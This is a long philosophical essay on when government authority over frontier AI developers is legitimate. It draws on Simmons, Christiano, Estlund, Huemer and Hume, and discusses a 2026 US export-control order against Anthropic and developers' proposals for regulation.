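# When is state authority over transformative AI legitimate?

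## What legitimacy means and what forms state control of AI can take

State authority over AI is legitimate if governments have the moral right to decide how companies build, release and use the most capable AI systems. Whether they have that right, and what would give it to them, is a question in political philosophy and AI governance. It is a recent case of an old problem, which Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. In this case, the government's orders usually go to a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. If officials order such a company to stop training a model or to hand it over, the company will probably obey because the state can fine it, close it or prosecute its managers, but whether it ought to obey is a separate question.

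On 12 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce ordered the American developer Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using two models called Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was generally available, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cybersecurity defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company switched both models off for all customers to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the evidence weak. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of export controls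 on a particular frontier model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, written for the US Congress.

Anthropic wrote that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said this order did not meet that standard.

### Acceptance, legality, justification and legitimacy

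One can judge the June order in at least four ways, and everyday talk of "legitimacy" runs them together.

An institution has acceptance when people believe it has the right to rule, whether or not it does. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced the belief to tradition, faith in a leader's charisma and trust in legality, and he cared about it because it makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit does. It is sensible for social scientists to measure this belief, but doing so leaves open whether the belief is correct. The American philosopher A. John Simmons argued in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999) that if legitimacy consisted in belief, a state could raise its own legitimacy by indoctrination. A poll that finds voters trust their government with AI measures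 only acceptance.

An order is legal if it follows from the law in force. The US government cited national security authorities for the June order, and courts can decide whether those authorities extend that far. Hale (2026), in *'Way out of line'*, reported a lawsuit over the restriction within two weeks. But a ruling for the government would not show that anyone should hold such a power, since authoritarian states also have statutes.

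To justify an arrangement is to show that it is, on balance, good or better than its alternatives. For Simmons, justifying the state means showing that some achievable kind of state is morally permissible and preferable to having no state. Legitimacy is an institution's moral right to make binding decisions and enforce them. Simmons divides it into three rights: the exclusive right to impose duties on subjects, the right to have them comply, and the right to coerce those who do not.

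Simmons uses the example of a business to explain the difference between justification and legitimacy. A business may be efficient, generous and useful, and may treat its willing customers very well, but it still has no right to make you a customer and send you a bill. Only some dealing between you and the business could give it that right, and Simmons holds that the same is true of states. By this reasoning, evidence that government oversight would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe helps to justify oversight, but does not by itself show that a particular government has the right to oversee a particular company.

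Simmons adds that a single act may be justified even if the actor has no right to rule. Even the Third Reich, he says, was justified in punishing rapists, because anyone may restrain a rapist. Similarly, if a model were about to help someone release a pathogen, whoever could switch it off might be justified in doing so, whether a ministry or an engineer. Stopping the model in that emergency would not by itself give the ministry the right to decide from then on which models the public can use.

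Philosophers disagree about how far the distinction applies. Simmons thinks legitimacy requires free consent, and he concludes that no existing state is legitimate towards even a majority of its subjects. Applied in full, his view would make AI laws illegitimate along with tax laws, so it would tell us little about AI in particular. Kantians reject the distinction altogether. They hold that nobody's rights are secure without a common coercive law, so everyone has a duty to submit to one, and the reasons that justify the state also bind its members. Simmons replies that a state can do its work even if a few people stay out.

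That reply seems weaker for dangerous AI than for most things states do. Someone who declines to buy insurance doesn't affect the insurer's other customers, but a single developer that trains a system everyone else has agreed not to train may defeat the whole agreement. Simmons can accept this point, since he allows that people may be bound where joining is the only way to meet a duty they already have. So one can drop his demand for individual consent, keep his distinction, and ask what, besides usefulness, entitles a government to any proposed power.

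### What a right to rule may contain

Authority is the claimed power to give others a duty to obey, as distinct from the power to force them. Philosophers disagree about what legitimate authority gives a government, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* sets out three answers. The weakest is permission to coerce. An army that occupies a country after a just war may have this permission, even though the inhabitants owe it no obedience and are free to try to escape. A stronger answer adds a duty on the subjects, either to obey or only not to interfere. The strongest is a right to rule, which means that subjects owe their obedience to the authority itself. On most accounts, a duty to obey requires subjects to comply with a command because the right body gave it, regardless of the command's merits.

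Anthropic's behaviour in June is consistent with every one of these. It shut the models down while calling the order a misunderstanding, and a company would act the same way whether it feared penalties or had a duty to obey. The difference matters when officials cannot observe what a developer does. Suppose a developer finds an alarming result in an internal test that no inspector would discover. If the state has a right to obedience and has required such reports, the developer owes it one. If the state has only a permission to coerce, the developer has no such duty, though it may have other moral reasons to report. Outsiders see little of what happens inside a training run, so any serious system of control depends heavily on duties of this kind.

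Non-interference is also the most a state can normally claim from people and governments abroad, who are not its subjects. The June order bound an American company, but it was meant to exclude foreigners.

### The forms of control

These distinctions apply to any regulated industry, but they matter more for transformative AI, which is AI able to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Such systems could do the work of the soldiers, officials and analysts whose cooperation rulers now need. Some errors that companies or states make in handling them could also be permanent.

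State control covers any binding government power over how advanced AI is built, released or used, from inspection to ownership. Voluntary testing falls just outside this definition because it is not binding. The table orders the main forms roughly by how much control they take from developers.

| Form | Who decides | What the state can compel | What a citizen can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer, after talks with officials | Nothing by law | Very little, as there is no order to appeal |
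| Mandatory audit | An agency, often through outside auditors | Records, test results, access for inspectors | The scope of the rule, and the findings if the agency publishes them |
| Licensing | An agency, before training or release | A halt until the developer meets the standard | The standard, and each grant or refusal |
| Control of chips and access | Trade and security officials | Who may buy hardware or use a model | Little, if officials keep their grounds secret |
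| Equity stake | A finance ministry or public fund | Whatever the shares' votes allow | How ministers use the holding, mainly through the legislature |
| State-run project | The executive, perhaps the military | The staff, the computers and the uses of the model | The budget and mandate, as far as legislators can see them |
| Prohibition | The legislature | An end to the banned work | The law itself, in court and at elections |

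Voluntary testing is the mildest form of state control on paper and in one respect the hardest to challenge. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the order rejects licensing and offers developers a 30-day route for giving officials access before release. In late September, six technology companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. They undertook to hire auditors by the end of 2026 and want an independent oversight board to meet by 31 January 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* from iDNES.cz. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) warns that such commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies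 that never signed.

Officials can also pressure companies. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that a new federal task force had told laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, the task force's vice chair, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Cato, a libertarian think tank that one would expect to be wary of regulators, says this may be jawboning, in which officials extract an agreement by threatening sanctions. The difficulty it identifies is real, because a company that signs under threat has no order to challenge in court.

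Mandatory reporting at least rests on a public rule. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters. The government learned more about the models but gained no power to block them.

When the state can block a model, much depends on who has to persuade whom. In a letter of 15 October 2026 to California's governor, Anthropic proposed that officials who find a serious risk should ask a court to stop the release, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. In September, a group of US senators had debated letting the government block the model itself, after which the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Congress broke for the elections without advancing the idea. Anthropic's plan suits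 developers because the state must convince a judge before anything stops. Under the senators' plan, the model may stay off the market while the company argues its case. Licensing requires the developer to satisfy officials before it can begin.

Control of access can work faster than any of these and leave the least evidence to examine. The Cairo Review's analyst believes that cloud providers, laboratories, intelligence agencies and White House officials improvised the June decision together, and says it is still unclear who had the authority to make it. This account relies partly on press reports, and many details remain secret or disputed.

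The last three rows show that the burden a measure places on companies is a poor guide to how much power it gives the state. A small non-voting shareholding, which some equity proposals favour, would give ministers less command over a developer than a licence does. A state-run project gives the executive the model itself and removes the company, which is usually the party with the money and legal standing to sue. A ban like the one in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes the most from developers, but if it also binds the government's own laboratories, it leaves officials with no system to misuse.

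### Control without ownership

The government took two models away from all their users without owning any shares in Anthropic. Full nationalization transfers a company, or decisive control over it, to the state. Writers on AI policy use "soft nationalization" for cases where a government gradually gains control over private developers by accumulating partial powers. The Cairo Review treats formal seizure as the extreme end of a continuum. The important differences along that continuum are who keeps the model, who may use it, who may release it, and who has final authority.

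It predicts that the United States will increase its control over AI in stages. Officials would begin with visibility, through reporting, evaluations and security requirements. They would then move to conditional permission, with a say over risky deployments and which users get access. The third stage would be operational integration, with classified development work under way and the state holding priority claims on hardware and power. Outright takeover would become a serious option only if all this failed or a crisis intervened. Four events could speed up the process: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on the models, or a sudden advance by China.

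Governments have practical reasons to stop short of ownership. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, intellectual property, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could resolve quickly. According to the Cairo Review, the most likely outcome in America resembles the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. It uses the term "state steering" for China. Beijing can already influence developers through security reviews, model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance, so it has less need to seize them, and doing so might drive away the engineers it depends on. The two governments could end up with similar influence over their developers, but American developers have more legal recourse if they refuse a government demand. Anthropic has sued the US government in a separate dispute and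 won part of its case, whereas a Chinese company that resists party guidance has no comparably independent court to turn to.

All of this is a forecast by one analyst, and the term "soft nationalization" can mislead. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as steps towards nationalization and concludes that AI is already being nationalized. By that standard, many governments nationalized their banks and drug companies long ago. The term is more useful as a reminder to consider who can stop a release, as well as who owns the company.

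### Legitimacy for one power at a time

A state can have a good general claim to rule and still lack the right to a particular power. Locke's theory, as Simmons reads it, implies this, because political power is legitimate only while rulers keep to the terms on which people granted it. The philosopher Joseph Raz reaches a similar conclusion without relying on consent. On his test, someone has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. The answer can vary by subject. An agency with able evaluators and incident reports from every developer may well judge the safety of a release better than any one company can, but it has no such advantage in deciding which political opinions a model may express.

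The burden of proof can vary as well. Simmons notes that we ask for a justification of coercion because we presume in favour of liberty, which puts the first burden on the state. How much the state must show ought to depend on what it takes, for how long, and whether anyone could reverse the decision. Thirty days of access for testing imposes little on a developer and then ends. A project that gave one government sole possession of a transformative system might be impossible to undo, so it would need a far stronger justification.

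A model can also do permanent harm, and if officials must wait for proof before they halt it, no later court ruling will undo that harm. This is a good argument for letting them order a short halt on incomplete evidence, with a prompt hearing afterwards. It does not justify lasting control, because a temporary halt gives time to gather the missing evidence. The June order lasted eighteen days, which counts in its favour. Its weakness was that the letter gave Anthropic no specific reasons to answer.

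## The case for presuming that governments are the rightful overseers

Presuming that a government is legitimate means treating its control as rightful until someone shows otherwise. The presumption matters most when the evidence is thin. If it had applied to the June order, Anthropic would have had to rebut reasons that officials had never given the company. Without the presumption, officials would have had to disclose their evidence or drop the order.

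People who would presume in the government's favour think Simmons's presumption of liberty is the wrong default for dangerous technology, because it would protect a company's liberty to put other people at risk. Their case combines arguments from security, equality and accountability.

### Security and the monopoly on force

The security argument goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that without a common power over them, people have to judge for themselves who threatens them. Even peaceable people will then arm themselves and may strike first, because they can't be sure their neighbours won't. Hobbes wanted everyone to hand this judgment to a single sovereign whose decisions bind them all. Max Weber later defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in a territory. Private people can still hold weapons under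 such a monopoly, and states license hunters, security guards and arms manufacturers, but the state makes the final decision on who may use force and on what terms.

In early 2026, while Anthropic and the Pentagon were arguing over the military's demand for "all lawful use" of the company's models, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery and other commentators applied this reasoning to AI companies. If a model could disable a country's power grid, the managers who control it would hold power comparable to a private army's. A state that let them alone decide when to use the model would have given up its monopoly on force.

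Developers' own descriptions of their products support the comparison. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" may soon follow the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model. He wanted models to be tested as rigorously as cars, aircraft and drugs, and the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of any that fail. A company that says this about its own models can hardly claim that releasing them is a private matter.

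But most of what people do with a model doesn't involve force, so the state's monopoly on force gives officials no say over the political opinions a chatbot expresses or the novels it helps to write. The argument also supports the authority of almost any government. Hobbes thought subjects owed obedience to nearly any sovereign able to protect them, which could include a military junta. So we need a further reason to prefer one kind of public authority to another.

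### Equality among people who disagree

Citizens can agree on the facts about AI and still disagree about what to do. One person would accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster cures, and another would refuse that risk whatever the benefit. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that justice requires us to settle such disagreements by giving everyone an equal say. We are all fallible, and we tend to mistake arrangements that suit us for arrangements that suit everyone. If one group decides alone, everyone else can see that it has ranked its judgment above theirs, whereas with an equal say even the losers can see that the procedure treated them as equals. Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises Christiano's view as requiring institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those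 people can recognise.

Christiano derives a duty to obey from this. If I break a democratic law because I think it is mistaken, I give my own judgment more weight than my fellow citizens'. A developer that trained a forbidden model because it trusted its own safety team over the legislature would do the same. This is the strong kind of authority, which binds a developer even where no inspector could check. Christiano limits this duty. A majority that votes to take away a minority's basic liberties no longer treats the minority's members as equals, so they have no duty to obey that decision.

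A company cannot offer people an equal say. Its shareholders vote in proportion to their holdings, and most of the people its models affect own no shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose, but the public does not choose them.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a reasonable point about harms to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. But competition gives people little say over the risk that someone engineers a pandemic with a model's help, since people who never used the model would catch the disease too.

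### Expertise and authorization

Developers know far more about their models than voters or most officials do, but that knowledge doesn't entitle them to decide. The American philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". My doctor may know which operation I need, but that gives her no right to perform it against my will. Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that every reasonable point of view must be able to accept a claim to rule, and that reasonable people will dispute any proposed list of the experts who should be in charge.

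AI is a good example, because well-informed people disagree about basic strategy. Amodei believes a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, while other specialists favour one or want an outright ban on the most capable systems. A citizen who deferred to "the experts" would first have to choose which ones to believe. Rost uses Estlund's point against rule by a superintelligent machine, but it applies equally to the people who would build one. That point also does not depend on doubts about expertise. Rost cites the philosopher Daniel Viehoff as rejecting rule by experts while granting that they know more.

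Estlund's argument also limits government agencies. On Raz's test, an agency could gain authority over developers by judging risks better than they do. Estlund would say that better judgment only makes the agency a good adviser, and that to have authority it also needs a mandate, which in a democracy the legislature can supply. Rost observes that legislatures already delegate to central banks and regulators, and that this works because those who delegate can monitor the agency, assess its performance and take the power back. An AI regulator could therefore hire people as knowledgeable as those at Anthropic and still answer to legislators who know much less.

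In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) studies the power of the software that now stands between people, including search engines, social networks and generative AI. He argues that such power can be acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and is held by people who have the authority to use it. An AI laboratory with admirable aims and careful release rules might meet the first two conditions, but it would still have to show who authorized it to build systems that could reorder everyone else's lives.

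A company's managers could justify their control of an AI system by saying that investors financed the work, customers bought the results and no law forbade it. That justification is good enough for a new kind of toaster, but it is much weaker for a system that could give its owner power over people who never invested or bought anything. Governments can at least point to an election and a statute, but Lazar's conditions apply to them too. An elected government that used AI to watch its critics would fail the condition on the ends that power serves, even if its statutes allowed the surveillance.

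### Removing, suing and investigating an overseer

Citizens can also vote out politicians who oversee AI badly. In November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Republicans had followed President Trump's lead and done little to pass legal safeguards on AI, while Democratic leaders have backed a bill. The public has no comparable way to replace the board of a developer whose safety policy it dislikes.

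However, nobody could vote on AI alone in the election, and the executive branch that issued the June order stays in place. Stanton expects that the White House might not welcome a new AI bill. The voters did change who writes the laws and who can call officials to testify.

Courts and investigators work between elections, and they can address a narrower question, such as whether the June order was lawful. Companies also face lawsuits and investigations, and Amodei holds that developers should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they have complied with every AI rule. But the state provides the courts and enforces their judgments. A company's accountability to outsiders therefore depends on public institutions that work, which is a reason both to want a government above the company and to worry about any government that has weakened its own courts.

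### If a company builds it, or a government does

The research organisation Forethought has compared possible builders of AI rather than overseers. It asks who would hold power if one project created artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match people at most intellectual work, and quickly pulled ahead of everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that somebody must decide whose instructions such a system ultimately follows.

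If the system follows the chief executive, Forethought thinks a de facto autocracy is likely. If it follows the company's formal governance, the chief executive might still outwit the board, collude with it and the largest shareholders, or ignore them once the system makes their cooperation unnecessary. Even if the board kept control, power would lie with the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance for controlling political power, and democracy is the best method anyone has tried for doing so. Forethought also expects a government to step in eventually, so a private project might end in a hasty public takeover anyway.

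Forethought presents this as unfinished work with weakly held conclusions. It claims only that government leadership looks more attractive the more seriously one takes the scenario in which the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government.

The same analysis also raises a serious problem for state-run projects. Forethought thinks a company is less likely than a government to end up ruling everyone, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can seize it if it becomes too powerful. A government's own project has no such higher authority over it, although rival states might threaten it. A president with sole command of an AGI could outwit or ignore a legislature, much as a chief executive could outwit or ignore a board. Elections and courts restrain presidents today partly because presidents need other people to carry out their orders,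 and an AGI could reduce that need.

I think this comparison favours public oversight of private builders more clearly than it favours the government building AI itself, because the government and a private builder can at least obstruct each other.

### What the developers asked for in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading developers published proposals on the same day, and they differed on the role of the state. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined federal legislation with five elements. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report, sets them out:

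- Developers would have to assess risks before they release a frontier model, and also when they begin to train one or use it internally. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or a third party that it authorizes, would test and audit the models. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, under a clear procedure.
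- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
- A developer would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the regulator could extend the wait. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement.
- Regulators could stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards fell behind its capabilities.

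Amodei wants a law because voluntary commitments fail if one company abandons them. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report, he argues that a single defection is enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own conduct illustrates the problem, since it plans to try a waiting period of 14 days, far shorter than the one it wants Congress to impose on everyone.

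In a post, OpenAI proposes that laboratories agree to limit how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the post does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. Altman wrote that "society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

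Christiano thinks citizens should settle this sort of question as equals. But "society" cannot inspect a data centre or issue an order. If no institution does so on its behalf, each laboratory will judge whether it has kept its own promise. OpenAI may not want that outcome, since Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. OpenAI also has reason to want rules that bind its rivals. It says it paused work on its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", without knowing whether others followed comparable standards.

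The two companies had already made different proposals in June. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared them and found that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's framework let the government block or reverse one.

Anthropic's support for regulation is evidence that the company accepts government oversight, but it doesn't show that the government has a right to regulate. Companies can ask for rules that suit them. In Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation*, Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says that American developers are losing ground to cheaper Chinese models and want protective barriers "which they will define". He offers no proof of this motive, and some of Amodei's proposals would be costly for Anthropic. His stronger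 objection is that officials cannot block models above a capability threshold until someone has worked out how to measure capability.

The AI blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the plan but doubts that it would constrain developers effectively. He thinks a developer could satisfy a reporting rule with documents that reveal little, and he accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework for a Californian law while keeping another "for real". If he is right, a government could be fully entitled to demand risk reports and still learn little from them.

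### How far the presumption reaches

These arguments make a good case that governments have a better claim to oversee AI than companies do, but that may not be enough. Someone who has mended an empty house's roof for years has a better claim to it than someone who has never visited, yet the house may belong to a third person. With the most dangerous AI, perhaps nobody should have the power at all. Representative Greg Casar takes roughly this view. He answered Amodei's essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

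The case also varies with the institutions behind a decision. Most of Christiano's argument could support a licensing law that Congress had debated and passed and that allowed appeals to a court. The argument gives much weaker support to the unexplained June order. Where a ruling party draws its own electoral districts, ignores court orders or keeps legislators uninformed, citizens have a less equal say and fewer ways to correct mistakes, so the presumption should be weaker.

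The security argument is nearly the only one that supports an authoritarian state's authority. China's government can stop a reckless developer, and a Chinese engineer may have good reason to comply when it does. But Chinese citizens can neither vote the government out nor challenge it in an independent court. Its individual orders may be justified when they prevent a disaster, even without a general presumption that it is entitled to control the technology. Even a democracy gives a vote only to its own citizens, though its decisions also create risks for people abroad.

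If an elected government has the right to decide how much AI risk to accept, it also has the right to accept more than advocates of regulation would like. Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress, and he won an election. Advocates can fairly reply that a stalled Congress has made no decision and that voters never chose the present lack of rules, but they could not say this if Congress debated a strict bill and voted it down.

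Defenders of the presumption reply that no state would pass a test that required flawless elections and courts. In the meantime, Altman, Amodei and a few others go on deciding which models to train. Everyone has to live with the results of those decisions, as they do with a government's. On this view, withholding authority from an imperfect democracy leaves that authority with companies that have a worse claim to it.

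The reply works against anyone who demands perfection before a government may act at all. It gives less support to a presumption covering every power a government might want, because legislators can grant some powers and withhold others. Granting the presumption too easily is also risky, because officials who can already count on deference have less reason to build what oversight requires. The Institute for Security and Technology noted in June that most of what OpenAI's proposed regime needed did not yet exist, including agreed thresholds and qualified assessors, and that much of the work fell to policymakers.

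## The case against presuming that governments are legitimate overseers

People reject the presumption that governments are legitimate overseers of AI for different reasons. Philosophical anarchists hold that no existing state has a general right to obedience. Constitutional thinkers in the tradition of the philosopher David Hume accept government but want its powers designed on the assumption that bad people will hold them. Liberal and libertarian writers on AI object mainly to particular kinds of control, such as public shareholdings in AI developers, because they expect politicians to misuse them.

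Anarchists, followers of Hume and libertarian critics would all oppose an unlimited state takeover of Anthropic, but they would judge a modest licensing law by different tests. An anarchist would ask whether each refusal of a licence was needed to prevent serious harm. A follower of Hume would ask who could overrule the licensing office, and a libertarian critic would ask whether the largest developers would write the standard.

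### No general right to obedience

Philosophical anarchists deny that people must obey an order just because a government gave it. On this view, each use of force needs its own defence. Philosophical anarchists need not want to abolish the state, however. De Anza College's *Philosophical anarchism* quotes Simmons, who is one of them, as saying that there are good reasons not to disrupt at least some illegitimate states.

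The American philosopher Michael Huemer made this case in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Symposium on Huemer's Problem of Political Authority*, by authority he means a power to bind everyone in a territory, on a huge range of subjects, whatever a rule's merits, with no human authority above it. He tests claims to this power by asking whether we would accept the same behaviour from a private person. In Cato Unbound's *The Problem of Authority* (2013), he imagines a man named Sam who demands money from his neighbours for a charity that helps poor children and locks up anyone who refuses. Almost everyone condemns Sam, yet many of the same people approve when a government taxes them for the same purpose. Similarly, if a rival company had ordered Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and threatened its managers with prison, we would call it extortion.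 Huemer would ask what gives the Department of Commerce a right that the rival lacks.

Huemer (2025), in *An Introduction to the Problem of Authority*, rejects the usual defense of state authority, which is that people consent to it by living in the state's territory, even though nobody signed a contract. He argues that the owner of a house can tell guests to obey or leave, but the state doesn't own the country. To claim that right over its territory, the state would already need the authority that the argument is supposed to prove. Accepting public services doesn't show consent either, because the state stops anyone else from running a rival police force or court system, and it applies the same laws to people who refuse its services. Cato Institute's *Beyond Government Authority*, a review of the book, also reports his argument that explicit dissent outweighs implied consent.

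Other philosophers say a government is legitimate if reasonable people would consent to it. Huemer replies with an example, retold in Practical Ethics' *So what if I would agree* (2013), in which Sue offers Joe a price for his car that any reasonable owner would accept. If Joe refuses, Sue still has no right to force him to sell.

Companies are a harder case for Huemer than private citizens, because founders choose to incorporate and get limited liability in return, while nobody chooses where to be born. A developer that signs a government contract has also actually agreed to its terms. Huemer could answer that founders have nowhere else to get a corporate charter. Even if that answer fails, the founders agreed to company law as it stood when they incorporated, which is much less than agreeing to any order that officials might later issue about their models.

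A second answer appeals to fair play, the principle that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme should bear their share of its burdens. AI developers rely on courts, police and public research, so perhaps they owe obedience in return. Simmons rejects this argument, which he had examined in an earlier book, *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*. He thinks people take on such an obligation only if they willingly accept the benefits, and most of us receive the state's protection whether we want it or not. Huemer takes fairness more seriously. According to Practical Ethics' *Government is good for you so do what you're told* (2013), he concludes that arguments from fairness and good consequences come closest to justifying authority, but that they can't show that only the state may use force, or that it may do so on any subject it likes.

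The remaining argument for state authority appeals to democracy. Huemer says that if three people in a group of five vote to take the other two's money, it is still theft, even though everyone had an equal vote. He is targeting arguments like Christiano's, but Christiano can agree that this is theft, because he sets limits on what majorities may do.

He also has a better reply in the case of AI. In the robbery, everyone knows before the vote whose money it is, though some commenters on Huemer's essay objected that even this depends on property rules that some authority has to uphold. By contrast, people have not settled whether a developer has a right to release a model that slightly raises everyone's risk of a pandemic. Ordinary morality forbids reckless danger, but it doesn't specify how much risk is too much. A vote on that limit would help determine the developer's rights, so we can't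 assume that the vote violates them.

### What an anarchist could let regulators do

Huemer's theory allows some regulation. Suppose a lifeboat is taking on water and too few passengers are willing to bail. He thinks you may draw a gun and order the others to help if persuasion fails and the boat will otherwise sink. But you may use only as much force as you need, and saving the boat doesn't entitle you to redistribute the passengers' money or tell them what to eat.

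By this standard, officials could halt a dangerous model in an emergency, as Simmons would also allow, if no milder step would work. They could probably demand test results from a developer whose models had shown dangerous abilities, much as a neighbour could insist on looking inside a shed that smelled of gas. They could not take half of the developer's shares to spread its profits, or dictate its chatbot's politics.

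But anyone on the boat may use the gun, which is awkward when the argument is applied to AI. If American officials may force a company to halt a model, then so may British officials or a rival laboratory, as long as the danger is real and they use no more force than necessary. They could also give the company contradictory orders. One might tell it to publish a security flaw so that users can protect themselves, while another tells it to keep the flaw secret until engineers have fixed it.

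A contributor to the Bleeding Heart Libertarians symposium criticises Huemer for assuming, in his lifeboat example, that people can meet their duties by acting on their own. Passengers can see the water and pick up a bucket, but a developer that wants to behave responsibly needs to know which tests count, who should see the results, and what its competitors will do. Someone has to choose one set of answers, so developers have a good reason to follow an agency that chooses them well. Huemer could accept this reason, since it holds only while the agency chooses well.

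Another problem is that Huemer gives a standard for which orders are justified but doesn't say who decides whether force is necessary, or how to settle disputes about particular orders. If Anthropic was right that the evidence behind the June order was weak, then on Huemer's view it had no duty to comply. But a company that is losing money while its model is switched off is a poor judge of whether the model is dangerous.

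### Designing powers for knaves

One can believe that governments have a right to rule and still want their powers set out on the assumption that officials will abuse them. In his 1741 essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume endorsed the maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave", a phrase Alexander Hamilton later borrowed. Hume admitted that the maxim is false of most people, but he thought it held in politics because people behave worse in groups. A man acting alone worries about his honour, but a party member can count on his party's approval for whatever helps it. And because an assembly follows its majority, a selfish majority can make the whole body act as though it had no honest members.

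An AI agency could therefore behave badly even if most of its staff were conscientious. An official who doubted the evidence for an order might still sign it because her colleagues valued loyalty.

Hume's remedy was to divide power so that each body serves the public by pursuing its own interest, but he thought formal division was not enough. Britain's House of Commons controlled the money and could have taken the Crown's powers one by one. He believed it held back because enough of its members wanted the offices the Crown could give them. So if we rely on Congress to supervise an AI agency, we have to ask what individual legislators would gain from doing so. Members of the president's own party may gain very little from embarrassing his officials.

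In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their book *The Reason of Rules* (1985), the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. You wouldn't hire a builder you thought was a crook, but your lawyer should still draft the contract as if he were one, because the contract is there for the case in which he cheats. They add that it is a mistake to plan for the average official, even if you know exactly how he behaves, because bad officials do more harm than good ones do good.

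Suppose, for example, that officials can misuse an AI system to a degree between 0 and 10, and that the harm they do is the square of that degree. An official at 5 does 25 units of harm, one at 2 does 4, and one at 8 does 64. Compared with the official at 5, the better one spares the public 21 units, but the worse one adds 39. If half of all officials are at 2 and half are at 8, the average official is at 5, but the average harm is 34. Someone who designed the rules for the average official would expect only 25 units of harm and would make the rules too weak. To expect the right amount, the designer would have to imagine an official at about 5.8, who is worse than average but far from the worst possible.

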